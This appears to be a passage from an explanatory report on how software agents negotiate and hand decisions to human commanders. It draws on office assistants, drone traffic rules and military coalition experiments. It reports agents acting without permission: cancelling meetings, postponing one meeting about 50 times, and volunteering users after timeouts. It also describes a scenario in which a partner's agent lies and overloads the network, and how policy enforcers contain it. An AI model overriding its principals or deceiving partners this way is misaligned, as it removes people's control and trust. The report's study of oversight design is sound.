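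The agent should take back control once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own. An agent that was right to ask never reaches that point if the loss grows at a steady rate and an answer is equally likely in every minute, because the agent learns nothing from silence. A time limit makes sense when the loss from waiting accelerates, or when a long silence suggests that no answer is coming, as with a jammed radio.

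Postponing is worthwhile when it reduces the expected penalty for waiting by more than the penalty for arranging it. At the bridge, both columns might have a ten-minute halt planned for later in the morning. Bringing it forward adds a penalty of 6 points, but only 2 of the 12 minutes of waiting are then wasted, so the total penalty for asking falls from 63 points to 29. In Scerri and colleagues' example, postponement helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high, because extra time doesn't help if the human will never reply and isn't needed if the reply is about to arrive. They also prove that no fixed number of postponements is best in every case. In random tests with up to 25 possible decision makers, though, the best strategy usually had fewer than eight steps.

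Users of the office system could also forbid certain actions or require the agent to consult them, which gave them some control in advance over how it handed over decisions. But the model assumes one team with shared goals, and *W* counts everyone's losses. An agent that counted only B's losses would put the 12-minute wait at 12 points instead of 48, and would ask far too often. It might even gain from asking, because A loses three times as much from every minute and may offer better terms to keep the agent from asking.

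### An agent that cannot concede

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explained why a negotiator can profit from having little authority. His example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. If the buyer's agent is authorized to pay at most $16,000, cannot get new instructions in time, and can prove both to the seller, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Another of his examples, in which two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one, resembles the bridge case.

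The deal in which A crosses first and lends the carrier yields a joint gain of 65 points, and we again assume that the agents can divide it as they like. A flexible mandate lets an agent accept any gain, and two agents with flexible mandates split the 65 points equally. A rigid mandate, which the other side can see, forbids an agent to accept less than 60 points.

| | A's mandate is flexible | A's mandate is rigid |
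|---|---|---|
| **B's mandate is flexible** | A gains 32.5, B gains 32.5 | A gains 60, B gains 5 |
| **B's mandate is rigid** | A gains 5, B gains 60 | No agreement, no gain |

The commander who visibly commits first to a rigid mandate gets 60 points, because the other does better to accept 5 than to get nothing. If both choose at the same time, each prefers to be rigid only if the other is flexible. When neither has a reason to expect the other to yield, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks the rigid mandate with probability 11/13. The talks then fail about 72 per cent of the time, and each column gains an average of 9 points, compared with 32.5 if both had stayed flexible.

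Schelling pointed out that when negotiators commit by letter, each can sign a final offer before the other's arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible terms. He added that a side known to be out of reach of messages has an advantage, because no announcement can deter it. Among military units, this would favor a column whose radio is known to be broken.

Visible mandates can also help both sides. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proved that if everyone knows the agents' contracts, any outcome that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other can become the only equilibrium. The contracts the commanders write determine which of these outcomes they get. They can avoid deadlock with a conditional mandate, such as "split the gain equally if the other agent's mandate has this clause, and otherwise concede nothing". *Commitment games with conditional information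 disclosure* extends the theory of such commitments to players with private information. The two agents would need to inspect each other's mandates, which coalition partners may not allow.

The prediction of deadlock also depends on commitments being absolute. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta models concessions as costly but possible, and finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. People may also exploit commitment less than theory predicts, as participants did in Chlaß and Miettinen's (2025) *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* when they could commit before an offer arrived. Software that a commander has tuned to get the best terms might not show this restraint.

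### Secret and changeable mandates

Most commanders would keep their agent's limits secret, so the other side could not verify the agent's claim that it is unable to concede. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that secret contracts do not change the possible equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that the principal could write a contract that makes the agent act as the principal would, and the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. A program needs no pay and does not tire, so it probably fits this case better than a human negotiator.

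Katz compared outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its own plan. Some of these depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out, such as refusing a poor offer that is still better than nothing. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, ask whether a secret contract can make such a threat believable. In their example, one player offers a second player either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the second refuses. Without an agent, the second player would accept $1, so the first offers $1. If the second player pays to hire an agent, and the first can see the hiring but not the instructions, the first may reason that nobody would pay for an agent only to accept $1. The first player would then conclude that the agent has been told to refuse $1, and offer $5.

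That inference is weak at the bridge. Commanders have practical reasons to use agents, so an agent's presence is little evidence of its instructions. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to games in which both sides can use agents with secret contracts, where delegation can support cooperation as well as toughness. Because so many outcomes are possible, a commander can learn little from the theory about what a secret limit will achieve.

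A mandate is even weaker if the commander can change it during the talks. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, use a similar game with 3 points to divide, in which the proposer offers the other side 1 or 2. If the receiving side's principal can revise the agent's contract at any time and at no cost, an order to refuse 1 point has no effect. Once the proposer offers 1 point, the principal and agent both gain by cancelling the order, and the proposer knows this.

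The order can survive if the principal cannot see what the other side offered. An agent that asks for permission to accept 1 point might have been offered 2 and want to keep the difference, so the principal refuses, and the proposer has to offer 2. In another game that Gerratana and Koçkesen analyse, where the two sides mainly need to match their choices, the advantage disappears even if the principal cannot see the offers. The advantage also depends on the possibility that the agent will cheat its own principal. If B's agent sends its commander a reliable record of every offer, the commander can safely relax the limit, and A knows this. Better oversight may therefore weaken B's bargaining position while reducing the risk of deadlock.

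Delay has a similar effect to ignorance. In Bester and Sákovics's *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, a seller's agent can break off the talks to get a new contract, and the time this takes preserves part of the advantage of a fixed mandate. The medical column loses 36 points if B's agent has to ask its commander, so A's agent would concede a lot to reach terms that B's agent can accept without asking. The ten-minute limit therefore gives B some bargaining power, even though B's commander could lift it, because the commander is slow to answer.

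### What an override does to a promise

The power to change an agent's decisions also applies after the agents have agreed, when the other side is relying on the promise. In the original contract net, the manager could cancel a task that the contractor had half finished. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, note that this worked because the programs were cooperative and wasted effort was no loss to the contractor. It would be a loss to B if B took the detour for a carrier that never came.

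One solution is to list the events that release A from its promise, such as new casualties. Sandholm and Lesser point out that nobody can foresee every such event, that the list grows quickly when it has to cover combinations of events, and that sometimes only one side can observe them. B cannot check how many wounded A has, so A's commander could report casualties that don't exist.

They propose a *leveled commitment contract* instead, in which either side may withdraw for any reason if it pays the other a penalty fixed in advance. If B expects A to deliver the carrier with a probability of only 0.4, the promise is worth 12 points to B, less than the 15 that the detour costs. A penalty of 5 points adds 3 on average, which makes the deal just acceptable. A penalty of 30 points, the carrier's full value to B, leaves B equally well off whether or not the carrier comes. A's commander can still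 keep the carrier when casualties arrive at 11:30, but gains from doing so only if it is then worth more than 30 points to A. Even after paying, A is 30 points better off than if B had crossed first.

Sandholm and Lesser prove that letting either side cancel a contract by paying a penalty can raise both sides' expected gains and make deals possible that neither would accept if they were fully binding. This holds even though each side may delay cancelling in the hope that the other will cancel first and pay the penalty, so the parties sometimes keep a contract that both would be better off without.

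The penalty works only if someone can collect it. A brigade headquarters that gives its units budgets of points could collect it, but contingents from two countries might have to settle in kind, for example with priority at the next crossing. Alternatively, A could hand over the carrier at the bridge. Neither side would then have to deliver later, so B would no longer depend on A's promise, but A would be without the vehicle for two more hours and could not get it back for new casualties unless B agreed.

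## Two deployed systems: office assistants and drone traffic

An agent can calculate when to ask its commander only if it has figures for the harm of waiting and of a wrong decision. Scerri and colleagues developed their method at the University of Southern California after agents without such figures wrongly cancelled meetings. The agents were part of Electric Elves, a system that a research group at the university built for its own use and ran around the clock from 1 June 2000.

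### Agents that moved meetings

*Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes how nine members of the group each had an agent called Friday. The agent tracked its user's movements through their calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS device outside it. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, the agent asked whether to cancel it, delay it or let it go ahead without them, and passed the answer on to the other participants. The agents also held a weekly auction to choose who would present at the next research meeting. Each agent's bid stated whether its user was able and willing to present.

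As at the bridge, each agent acted for one person, and its decisions took up other people's time. The users were colleagues who wanted the meetings to take place, so their interests conflicted much less than those of two columns at a crossing. The users' interests conflicted most in the auction, where somebody had to take on the work.

The agents learned their first mandates from their users. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes how this worked in an early prototype. When a user was running late, the agent suggested a remedy, such as a five-minute delay. The user chose what to do and ticked a box to show whether the agent should ask for confirmation in similar situations. A standard learning program used these answers to build two decision trees, which are branching series of questions about the user and the meeting. One tree predicted the user's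 choice from eleven facts, such as the meeting's time and number of attendees. The other used twelve facts to predict whether the user would want to be asked.

Five people tried the prototype for two weeks, and Scerri and colleagues give results for two of them. One user's agent stopped making errors after the first ten of 20 meetings, and that user let it decide everything. The other user tended to pick a different remedy each time. That user's agent was still making errors after ten meetings and was not allowed to make any decisions.

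Both users reacted sensibly to the little they had seen. An agent that gets one meeting in ten wrong still has about a one-in-three chance of getting ten in a row right. Users also learn little from ten ordinary meetings about how an agent will handle an unusual one.

### Four failures and a redesign

In the prototype, some users wanted to make a decision themselves but could not be reached when it came up. Their agents then waited indefinitely, leaving the other agents without an answer. The group added a five-minute limit, after which an agent that had received no reply acted on its own prediction. The system went into daily use with this rule, and Scerri and colleagues report four failures.

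| What the agent did | Why |
|---|---|
| Cancelled its user's meeting with the division director | It had drawn too general a rule from its examples |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | Its user did not reply, and when the time ran out it acted on a wrong prediction |
| Postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It followed its rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else |
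| Volunteered its user for a presentation the user did not want to give | It had drawn too general a rule from a few examples, and the time ran out before its user replied |

The time limit caused problems in exactly the cases where the user had kept control. An agent asked for confirmation because its user did not trust it with that kind of decision. If no answer came within five minutes, it made the decision anyway, using the prediction the user had not trusted and no new information. A similar rule for B's agent, "ask about any delay over ten minutes, and accept if no answer comes in five", would in practice let it accept every such delay, because B's commander takes 12 minutes to reply.

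Each of the 50 five-minute postponements was harmless by itself and may well have been what the user wanted. Together they came to about four hours, but the agent's rule did not track the total. Neither poor learning nor a missing reply caused the postponements.

The group replaced the decision trees with a Markov decision process, a model that assigns probabilities and penalties to possible outcomes, and used it to compute the best action for every situation in advance. In an example from Chalupsky and colleagues, if the user has not arrived five minutes before a meeting, the agent asks what to do. It is still waiting for an answer when the meeting is due to start, and five minutes later it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

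A postponement does less harm than a cancellation if the agent has misjudged its user. Because the model includes the inconvenience to everyone at the meeting, one long delay can be better than several short ones.

Somebody still has to choose the model's costs. A model that treats a meeting with the director like any other meeting could cancel it again. Users can guard against this by forbidding particular actions, which works even if the costs are wrong, but only if they have thought of the case beforehand.

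In experiments with the model, Scerri and colleagues found that agents made more decisions on their own when the penalty for changing the team's arrangements was very low or very high than when it was in between. A commander who raises the penalty for a delay to make an agent ask more often might therefore make it ask less often.

### What seven months of use can show

Chalupsky and colleagues report that the agents monitored 1,128 meetings. The agents rescheduled 230 on their own, and people rescheduled another 55 by hand. The agents settled six of eight auctions for the presentation slot. People stepped in for the other two, once to give the slot to a visitor. The group noticed that its members sent fewer emails about being late and spent less time waiting for one another in meeting rooms.

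These figures show that nine people could use such agents for months and that the agents did much of the rescheduling, but not how good the agents' decisions were. The people who judged the system useful had also built it, and Chalupsky and colleagues do not report how many of the 230 changes the users would have made themselves. No similar group worked without agents over the same months, so emails about lateness might have become rarer for other reasons, such as the group cancelling meetings over the summer.

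The failures are better evidence than the successes because they don't depend on a comparison. A single wrongly cancelled meeting proves that the design allowed it, and anyone who can read the rule the agent followed can trace the cause. But without a count of failures before and after the redesign, nobody can tell how much the redesign helped.

Some bad outcomes can occur without any agent failing. Scerri and colleagues imagined two junior researchers whose agents volunteer them for a demonstration that has two places. Each agent has done what its user wanted, but the head of department would rather send someone senior. They therefore proposed a separate level of control, at which a person can change the team's decision without changing the individual agents. Their tool showed that person the state of the team, which it worked out from messages the agents were already exchanging. A brigade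 headquarters that knew about C could use such a tool to stop the engineers' detour, even though both agents had followed their orders.

### Private facts and borrowed refusals

To do their work, the agents shared information that people in an office often keep to themselves. They posted their users' locations on a web page, which Chalupsky and colleagues list as a benefit because it saved people from having to look for each other. The same page could show that someone was still at home when a meeting began. The auctions were also open, and Scerri and colleagues reproduce a screen that let the group see that one member was able to give a presentation but unwilling. In conversation he could have used a busy week as an excuse, but his agent had to fill in a field for willingness that everyone could see.

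Members of the project later reported that some users also let their agents turn down requests for them, so that colleagues would attribute the refusal to the software. This is an anecdote from one small group, but the appeal is easy to understand, because a colleague who might press a person for a reason can hardly press a program. The refusal still came from the user, who had either trained the agent to give it or chosen not to overrule it.

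A commander could do the same with a limit. If B's agent rejects any wait longer than ten minutes and A's wounded are held up, B's commander can accurately tell A's that the software would not allow a longer wait, without saying who set the limit. Only someone who can check B's settings and see who last changed them would know.

### How competing drone operators keep apart

Commercial drones now have a system for settling who may use which route, and it leaves the software much less to decide. In the United States, it covers flights at or below 400 feet, where air traffic controllers do not provide their usual services. *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a US government working paper presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, describes the system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees it but does not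 assign routes. Operators use software from competing service providers or provide their own, and the providers must share data.

The exchange follows an industry standard from ASTM International. Before a flight, the provider's software describes the route as a series of volumes, each a block of airspace with a start and an end time. It then checks a shared index for other providers with flights planned nearby. The index does not contain the details of those flights, so the software requests them from the providers and checks whether any volume overlaps with its own in both space and time. If none does, it registers the new flight. The index accepts the registration only if the provider has the current version of every plan in the area, which prevents two providers from unknowingly claiming the same space at the same moment.

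If two flights overlap, the one registered later has to change its route, height or time, or stay on the ground. The standard also allows a flight with higher priority to claim space that another flight has already reserved, in which case the displaced flight's provider is notified and has to plan again. The regulator decides which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. ICAO's paper lists prioritisation among the features still to be added in the United States, so for now the flight registered first keeps the space there.

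The European Union's U-space regulation, adopted in 2021, makes this check a condition of authorisation. In airspace that a member state has designated for the purpose, an operator needs an authorisation for each flight, and a certified provider may grant it only if the route does not cross another authorised flight in space and time. Providers give priority to special operations, such as medical flights, police work and firefighting, and process other requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. They must also change or withdraw an authorisation if a new airspace restriction or a crewed aircraft conflicts with the flight.

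None of this involves negotiation through offers and counter-offers. The software for the later flight chooses only among its own routes. It cannot offer anything in exchange for the space it wanted, and the software for the earlier flight never receives a request to give way. The standard has no equivalent of the tokens that simulated control centres trade in Im and colleagues' work.

People did the bargaining before the flights. Companies adapted an international data-sharing agreement for use in the United States and set up two committees to run it, with a representative from each provider that signed and observers from the FAA and NASA. The companies thus jointly exercised prior control over rules that bind all their software. In the bridge example, by contrast, each commander sets a limit alone and doesn't know the other's.

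At the bridge, the order of registration would not depend on urgency, so the engineers could easily come first. Operators also lose nothing by registering, so they have a reason to claim early and to claim too much. Suppose B's agent reserves the bridge from 9:50 to 10:40 as a precaution, though it needs only 20 minutes. A's agent finds the bridge taken, and its best option is the 35-minute detour. A loses 105 points and B loses none. Priority for medical traffic would solve that problem, but not C's.

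### American rules and the people they hold responsible

In July 2024 the FAA accepted the first two services for detecting conflicts between planned flights, from the delivery companies Zipline and Wing. It accepted two more that October, from DroneUp and ANRA Technologies. By June 2025 twelve providers had signed the data-sharing agreement and were at various stages of review. Approved providers had extended their services to new areas in Arkansas, New York, North Carolina, Texas and Utah.

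ICAO's paper gives no figures for how many planned flights overlapped, how often a later flight had to move or whose flights moved most. Reinaldo Negron of Wing, which has an obvious interest in the matter, says in Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM* that independently verified research and operating data confirm that drones can share the airspace safely. A collision-free record would support that claim only moderately. After 100,000 flights without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 100,000, by the usual statistical standard. Where few drones fly, most would also miss each other even if no software compared their routes. To measure what the exchange of plans contributes, someone would have to compare similar traffic with and without it, or at least count the overlaps it removed.

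These approvals came case by case, and the permanent rules are not yet final. The FAA proposed them in August 2025 as two new parts of the federal aviation regulations. As Commercial UAV News explains, Part 108 covers operators who fly drones beyond their line of sight, and Part 146 covers the data services they rely on. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final version of Part 108 since 10 July 2026, and the legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December.

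The best-known dispute over the proposal concerns crewed aircraft. Drones would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless it broadcasts its position, is taking off or landing, or is in the airspace around a busy airport or over the most densely populated areas (Crowell & Moring, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, 2026). A crewed aircraft could thus gain priority by revealing where it is. An army could similarly let a column go first at a crossing only if it shares its position and schedule.

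Such a broadcast does not bring the aircraft into the exchange of flight plans. General Aviation News (2025) quotes an analysis by the Experimental Aircraft Association, a pilots' group, that calls the exchange "strictly a drone-to-drone service". An aircraft outside the system is in much the same position as C at the bridge, because software that compares registered plans can protect only those who register.

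Jason Day, who writes on public safety for the trade site Autonomy Global, objects that the proposal gives rescue and police drones no clear way to get priority in an emergency. If the final rule doesn't change this, a drone carrying blood might have to plan around a parcel delivery that registered earlier.

Responsibility is more settled. Under the current US system, operators and their service providers are responsible for coordinating and carrying out flights, and the FAA supervises. The proposed rule would keep that division and make the duties more specific. Operators would have to identify and reduce the hazards of their flights, according to the FAA's summary. Providers would need a certificate, plus a separate authorisation for each service they offer, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

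An operator could also be its own provider, as Wing and Zipline already are. The same company then wants the route and runs the software that checks whether it is free. A dishonest or careless provider could ignore a rival's flight, but the rival has a record of its own plan, and the index records which plans the provider obtained before it registered. An investigator could use these records to find out whose software was at fault without having to establish any program's intent.

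The duties do not settle every case. If a provider passes on an outdated plan and two drones collide, the operator has relied on an FAA-approved service, and the provider did not fly either drone. A commentary in Autonomy Global predicts that liability disputes will depend less on pilot error and more on errors in data and algorithms.

### Discretion and the chance to repair

The office agents had wide discretion and few rules about who would answer for a mistake. This was acceptable because mistakes did little harm and were easy to notice. A user who found a meeting wrongly cancelled could write to eight colleagues and hold it after all, and the colleagues knew whom to ask. Drone operators cannot undo a collision, and they may never meet their competitors. They gave their software fixed rules and almost no discretion, and accepted that an urgent flight may sometimes have to go around a non-urgent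 one.

For two columns at a bridge, the crossing poses the same problem as drone traffic, because once the engineers are on the bridge, no commander can give the medical column back the time it has lost. The loan of the carrier is more like a meeting, because the agents agree on it at 10:00 for noon, which gives each commander two hours to notice a bad bargain and object. A force could therefore fix the order of crossing by rule and let the agents negotiate the loan. But B takes the detour in return for the loan, and cancelling the loan would not undo the detour.

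## Military demonstrations and field exercises

Drone companies agreed on common rules because none of them could control a rival's software. Partners in a military coalition have the same problem, since each country brings its own agents and may not let the others inspect them. The Coalition Agents Experiment (CoAX), which ran from 2000 to 2002 with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the UK Ministry of Defence, explored how such agents could work together.

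### Rules that bind an agent from outside

The CoAX scenario was set in Binni, an invented African country where a United Nations force tries to keep apart the armies of two neighbours, Gao and Agadez. The developers grouped the force's agents into domains that matched its organisation. Each country had a domain, as did the coalition headquarters, the air headquarters and services such as weather forecasting. A manager program in each domain registered the agents and administered their rules.

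The rules came from a system called KAoS, which Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues describe in detail in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*. A KAoS policy permits, forbids or requires an action, but leaves the agent to work out how to do its job. An administrator writes the policy, and the system checks it against existing policies and sends it to a guard, a program that watches over particular agents. The guard switches on an enforcer, which checks each action the policy covers and blocks those it forbids. The agent does not have to consent to the policy or have information about it, so the policy also binds faulty or hostile agents.

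B's ten-minute limit at the bridge could be written into the agent's own code, but a programming error might then disable it. If the limit were a KAoS policy instead, it would block any message that accepted a longer delay without the commander's approval, whatever the agent had calculated.

How strongly a policy can be enforced depends on where the enforcer runs. Enforcement is strongest in the operating system or virtual machine that runs the agent, because it covers every program running there, whoever wrote it. An enforcer in the shared messaging platform covers only agents whose developers have connected them to it, and KAoS gives other agents very few permissions. Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions. If a policy requires an agent to report every five minutes, an enforcer can detect a missing report and then reduce the agent's permissions or send the report itself. Likewise,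 KAoS could stop B's agent from conceding too much, but if A failed to deliver the carrier at noon, KAoS could only react afterwards.

Policies can also contradict one another. In one CoAX episode, the invented country of Arabello joins the coalition and offers data from its underwater sensors. Arabello's headquarters has forbidden its agents to send messages outside its domain. Its administrators then allow one intelligence agent to send reports on enemy submarines to the coalition, and give this permission a higher priority than the ban. KAoS keeps the permission and narrows the ban to exclude those reports. The intelligence agent still cannot write to anyone outside the coalition or report on Arabello's own ships, and Arabello's other agents still cannot send messages outside the domain. An administrator approves the result before it takes effect.

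Arabello wrote these rules for its own agents. A brigade headquarters would need a domain containing both A's and B's agents to bind them at once.

### A partner that lies and overloads the network

Gao belongs to the coalition as the host nation, although the other members distrust it. Its agent therefore ran in a virtual machine that could measure and limit the agent's use of processors, disks and the network. In Allsopp and colleagues' scenario, Gao sends its partners false information, and when that fails, its agent consumes so much computing power that the other agents slow down. The guard detects the excess and changes the policy automatically, and the virtual machine cuts the agent's resources. A human operator can then cut them further.

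The threshold is a form of prior control, and the operator's further cuts are real-time control. But the method works only if the misconduct is measurable, and a false report can be short, correctly formatted and within every resource limit. The coalition in the story also catches Gao's false reports, after taking special steps to monitor what passes to and from Gao. The last CoAX demonstration added an agent that rated sources by reputation, uncertainty and the age of their information. Reputation gives little protection against a partner that has been honest until now. If A's agent exaggerated the number of wounded for the first time at the bridge, such a rating would not reveal it.

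### Conflicts between permitted plans

Two plans can comply with every policy and still conflict. In the CoAX scenario, aircraft are on their way to burn a strip of land between the two armies when journalists report that the strip crosses a safari park. The air planners change their targets and timings, which creates conflicts with the coalition's medical and humanitarian operations.

To find such conflicts, the planners used an agent from the University of Michigan that compared their plan with those of other headquarters. It compared outlines first, then added detail where this might produce a better solution. At the bridge, an outline might show that both columns need the crossing between 10:00 and 11:00, so one would have to stay away for an hour, but a more detailed plan would show that each needs it for only 20 minutes. The agent ranked the possible solutions, and people chose among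 them.

Such an agent could have protected C. If C's headquarters had submitted a plan that needed the engineers on time, the agent could have found the conflict with B's detour, even though neither column knew about C. But if C's need arose at 9:50, C's headquarters had only ten minutes to update its plan.

The last demonstration took place in Newport, Rhode Island, in October 2002, with about 20 organisations and more than 60 agents. Wark, Zschorn and colleagues, in *Dynamic Agent Systems in the CoAX Binni 2002 Experiment*, describe an episode that resembles the loan of the carrier. A submarine damages an Australian ship, and the ship's agent looks for helicopters elsewhere in the coalition to evacuate the wounded. It picks the helicopter that can reach the nearest suitable hospital soonest, puts the most urgent cases on board first, and finds more helicopters if any wounded are left. The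 ship's commander can accept, reject or change the messages the Australian agents send to the coalition.

For convenience, however, a single program represented the coalition's logistics and listed which helicopters were available. Its offers came with no conditions, and no foreign commander wanted the same helicopter for something else, so nobody had to be persuaded to lend one.

The demonstrations were scripted. In a briefing for the event, CoAX gave its aim as "To show, with conviction" that agents help to build a coalition command system. When the developers built the defence, they already knew how Gao would attack. The demonstrations showed that the parts could work together, but not how often the guard would miss an attack or cut off a partner that was merely busy. An independent team that chose its own attacks could have measured those error rates.

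Allsopp and colleagues linked two real military systems, a British tool for planning air operations and an American one for scheduling transport flights. In the British tool, every mission had to end where it started, while an American mission could be any collection of flights. Some American plans therefore had no fully valid equivalent in the British tool. Agents from two columns could have similar trouble with a phrase like "free at noon", which might mean the carrier is empty at noon or that it has already reached B.

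### Changing a plan without wrecking it

A later DARPA programme, COORDINATORs, dealt with plans that go wrong during a mission. Each unit had an agent that held the unit's part of the plan and worked with the other agents to change timings and assignments. According to USC Viterbi's *ISI Software to Blow Away the Fog of War Excels in Trials* (2007), when a unit fell behind, its agent would alert the commander and propose several solutions. The commander would select one, the system would send new orders to every affected unit, and the units would confirm them.

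The military agents would only suggest options in the near term, but the programme's manager, Tom Wagner, wanted them to do more eventually. In AFCEA's *Software System Manages Schedules for Troops*, written before the 2007 trials, he describes an agent that would choose whether to ask at once, ask later or decide alone, based on much the same quantities that Scerri and colleagues had used for their office agents.

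Three research teams first competed in simulations, where the agents made the changes themselves. *Criticality Metrics for Distributed Plan and Schedule Management* (Maheswaran and Szekely, 2008) describes each mission as a tree of tasks. Some tasks succeed only if all their parts succeed, while others need only one. A task can also make another task possible or rule it out. Each agent sees only its own part of the tree, so it may not know that a small delay will make the whole mission fail.

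The winning system, Criticality-Sensitive Coordination (CSC), makes up for this by passing simple numbers through the tree. The most important is a task's *backbone value*, an estimate of the probability that the mission will fail if the task fails. If a task needs all its parts, each part gets the task's full value, but if any one part is enough, the parts that can still succeed share the value equally.

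Suppose the mission is C's operation, which needs both fuel and engineers, and B is one of three units that could supply the engineers. The mission has a value of 1, so fuel and engineers each have a value of 1, and B's value is one third. If the other two units drop out, B's value rises to 1. B's agent can then tell that B's arrival is essential, even with no other information about C.

This method would deal with a need that arises at 9:50 better than the others described so far, because the numbers update as events happen. But someone has to put B's arrival and C's operation in the same tree, and every unit has to report honestly.

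CSC agents use these numbers to choose among a few simple changes. An idle agent may add one task that can start immediately, but must drop it if a planned task becomes ready. An agent may also abandon a task that can no longer help, or replace a task with a similar one that is quicker or safer. In *Predictability & Criticality Metrics for Coordination in Complex Environments*, Maheswaran, Szekely and colleagues (2008) explain that they left out more ambitious changes because a slightly wrong estimate can conceal a disastrous outcome. Their agents therefore first rule out changes whose harm they cannot predict, then pick the most useful of the rest.

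An outside contractor wrote 416 missions for 25 to 70 agents. The table gives average scores, with the best result on each mission counted as 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CSC | 98 |
| Schedules with flexible start times | 80 |
| Filling idle time with random tasks | 77 |
| Markov decision processes | 56 |
| Original schedule, with delayed starts where necessary | 38 |

The random method nearly matched one of the elaborate systems and beat the other. It dropped its extra tasks whenever planned work was ready, so it rarely caused much harm. Choosing tasks by immediate value worked far worse. When agents began without a schedule, those that picked random tasks averaged 48 points, while those that always picked the most valuable task averaged 5. Valuable tasks tended to take longer and kept agents from work that the rest of the mission depended on.

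The team that used Markov decision processes contributed some missions designed to suit its own method. CSC did worse on these, averaging 24 compared with 88 for that team's system. In every simulation, all the agents worked for the same total score, so the results are good evidence about repairing a shared plan but don't cover agents whose commanders want different things.

### Tablets against radios

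DARPA then paid for field exercises with people, which Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues report in *Human-Guided Real-Time Multi-Agent Coordination in Dynamic Uncertain Domains*. Teams of ten responded to an imaginary disaster, with eight people in the field and two at a base. They earned points for taking the injured to hospital and for repairing gas, power and water supplies before time ran out. Both teams had radios, and one also had tablets that ran the CSC agents. An independent group chose the scenarios and gave both teams most of the details a day in advance.

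The scenarios required people to coordinate. Two team members had to meet to load a critically injured person or clear a road. Repairs could fail, and anyone who surveyed a damaged site might be injured and need treatment. Usually only the person at the site knew what had happened.

In Rome, New York, the tablet team lost two of the three scenarios. Its members could give the agents only one kind of strategy, a list of sites for the whole team to visit in order, and the agents decided what to do at each site. Maheswaran and colleagues noticed that the radio team's strategies were much more sophisticated, although the team carried them out less well than the software could.

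In three more scenarios in Herndon, Virginia, users could divide the team into groups, give each group its own tasks and restrict what it did. A user could tell two specialists to do everything at a site except water repairs, and to switch to rescuing the injured in the last ten minutes. Another instruction made two people each rescue two critically injured patients before anyone else. Users decided where people went and which tasks they skipped, and the agents assigned the individual jobs.

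This time the tablet team did better than the radio team. Maheswaran and colleagues also ran the Herndon scenarios in simulation, where the full system came within 200 points of its field scores. In the three scenarios, it scored 5.8, 8.4 and 24.8 per cent more than a simpler version that chose repairs at random and rescued people in order of deadline. The simpler version still beat the radio team's score in the first two scenarios, so clever decisions at each site cannot explain the tablet team's whole advantage.

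The users' strategy apparently mattered more. In simulations, Maheswaran and colleagues replaced it with simpler strategies that varied the number of clinics to repair and the number of groups. The users' strategy did significantly better than all of these in every scenario, mainly because it stopped agents from doing tasks that weren't worth the time. The simulations are better evidence for the value of guidance than the change from defeat in Rome to victory in Herndon, because they changed only the strategy within each scenario. Between the two exercises, the location and scenarios also changed, and the developers had studied how the radio team played.

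The guidance was a form of prior control because the system did not yet let users easily change it once a scenario had begun. Like B's ten-minute limit, it gave the agents instructions but not the intent behind them.

One part of the design would be hard to transfer to the bridge. Whenever people arrived to work on a task, their agents handed all decisions about it to a single agent, which released anyone whose skills the task didn't require. This is efficient within one team, but it could let A's software control B's vehicles if two columns used it.

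### Instructions that people refuse

Even a good agreement between agents fails if the people who have to carry it out won't do so. AtomicOrchid, a civilian game played on a university campus in Britain, gives some idea of when that happens. Players ran around rescuing imaginary people, animals and materials from a radioactive cloud. Each rescue needed two players with the right roles, and a planning agent decided who should team up and where they should go. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, by Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, compares two arrangements, with two games of each. In one, the agent sent instructions directly to the players while a human headquarters watched. In the other, headquarters had to approve or change each assignment first.

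| | Agent instructs players directly | Headquarters approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by both players | 24 | 30 |
| Rejected | 11 | 1 |
| No reply from one or both players | 16 | 8 |
| Assignments completed | 21 | 28 |
| Share of all targets rescued | 71.8% | 70% |

Players followed 21 of the 23 direct instructions that gave an existing pair a new task after it had finished the last one. They followed half of those that split up a pair that was between tasks, and 22 per cent of those that interrupted a task. They followed one of the 17 instructions that paired players who were not close to each other. When one player was told to leave a partner halfway to a target, the partner asked, "Do they know we are already on the task?" Another pair decided to ignore the agent altogether.

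The agent's plans minimised travel and maximised rescues, but did not account for the time players spent arguing or looking for a new partner. The detour at the bridge also interrupts the engineers, who have arrived and expect to cross. If their crews react like the players, B's agent could agree to a detour that B's drivers are slow to take, while A's column waits for a bridge that should be clear.

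When the agent gave the instructions, headquarters had the authority to intervene but no effective way to do so. It could only send text messages, and players acted on just five of its 16 instructions. Its members said afterwards that they felt they were supporting the agent rather than taking control.

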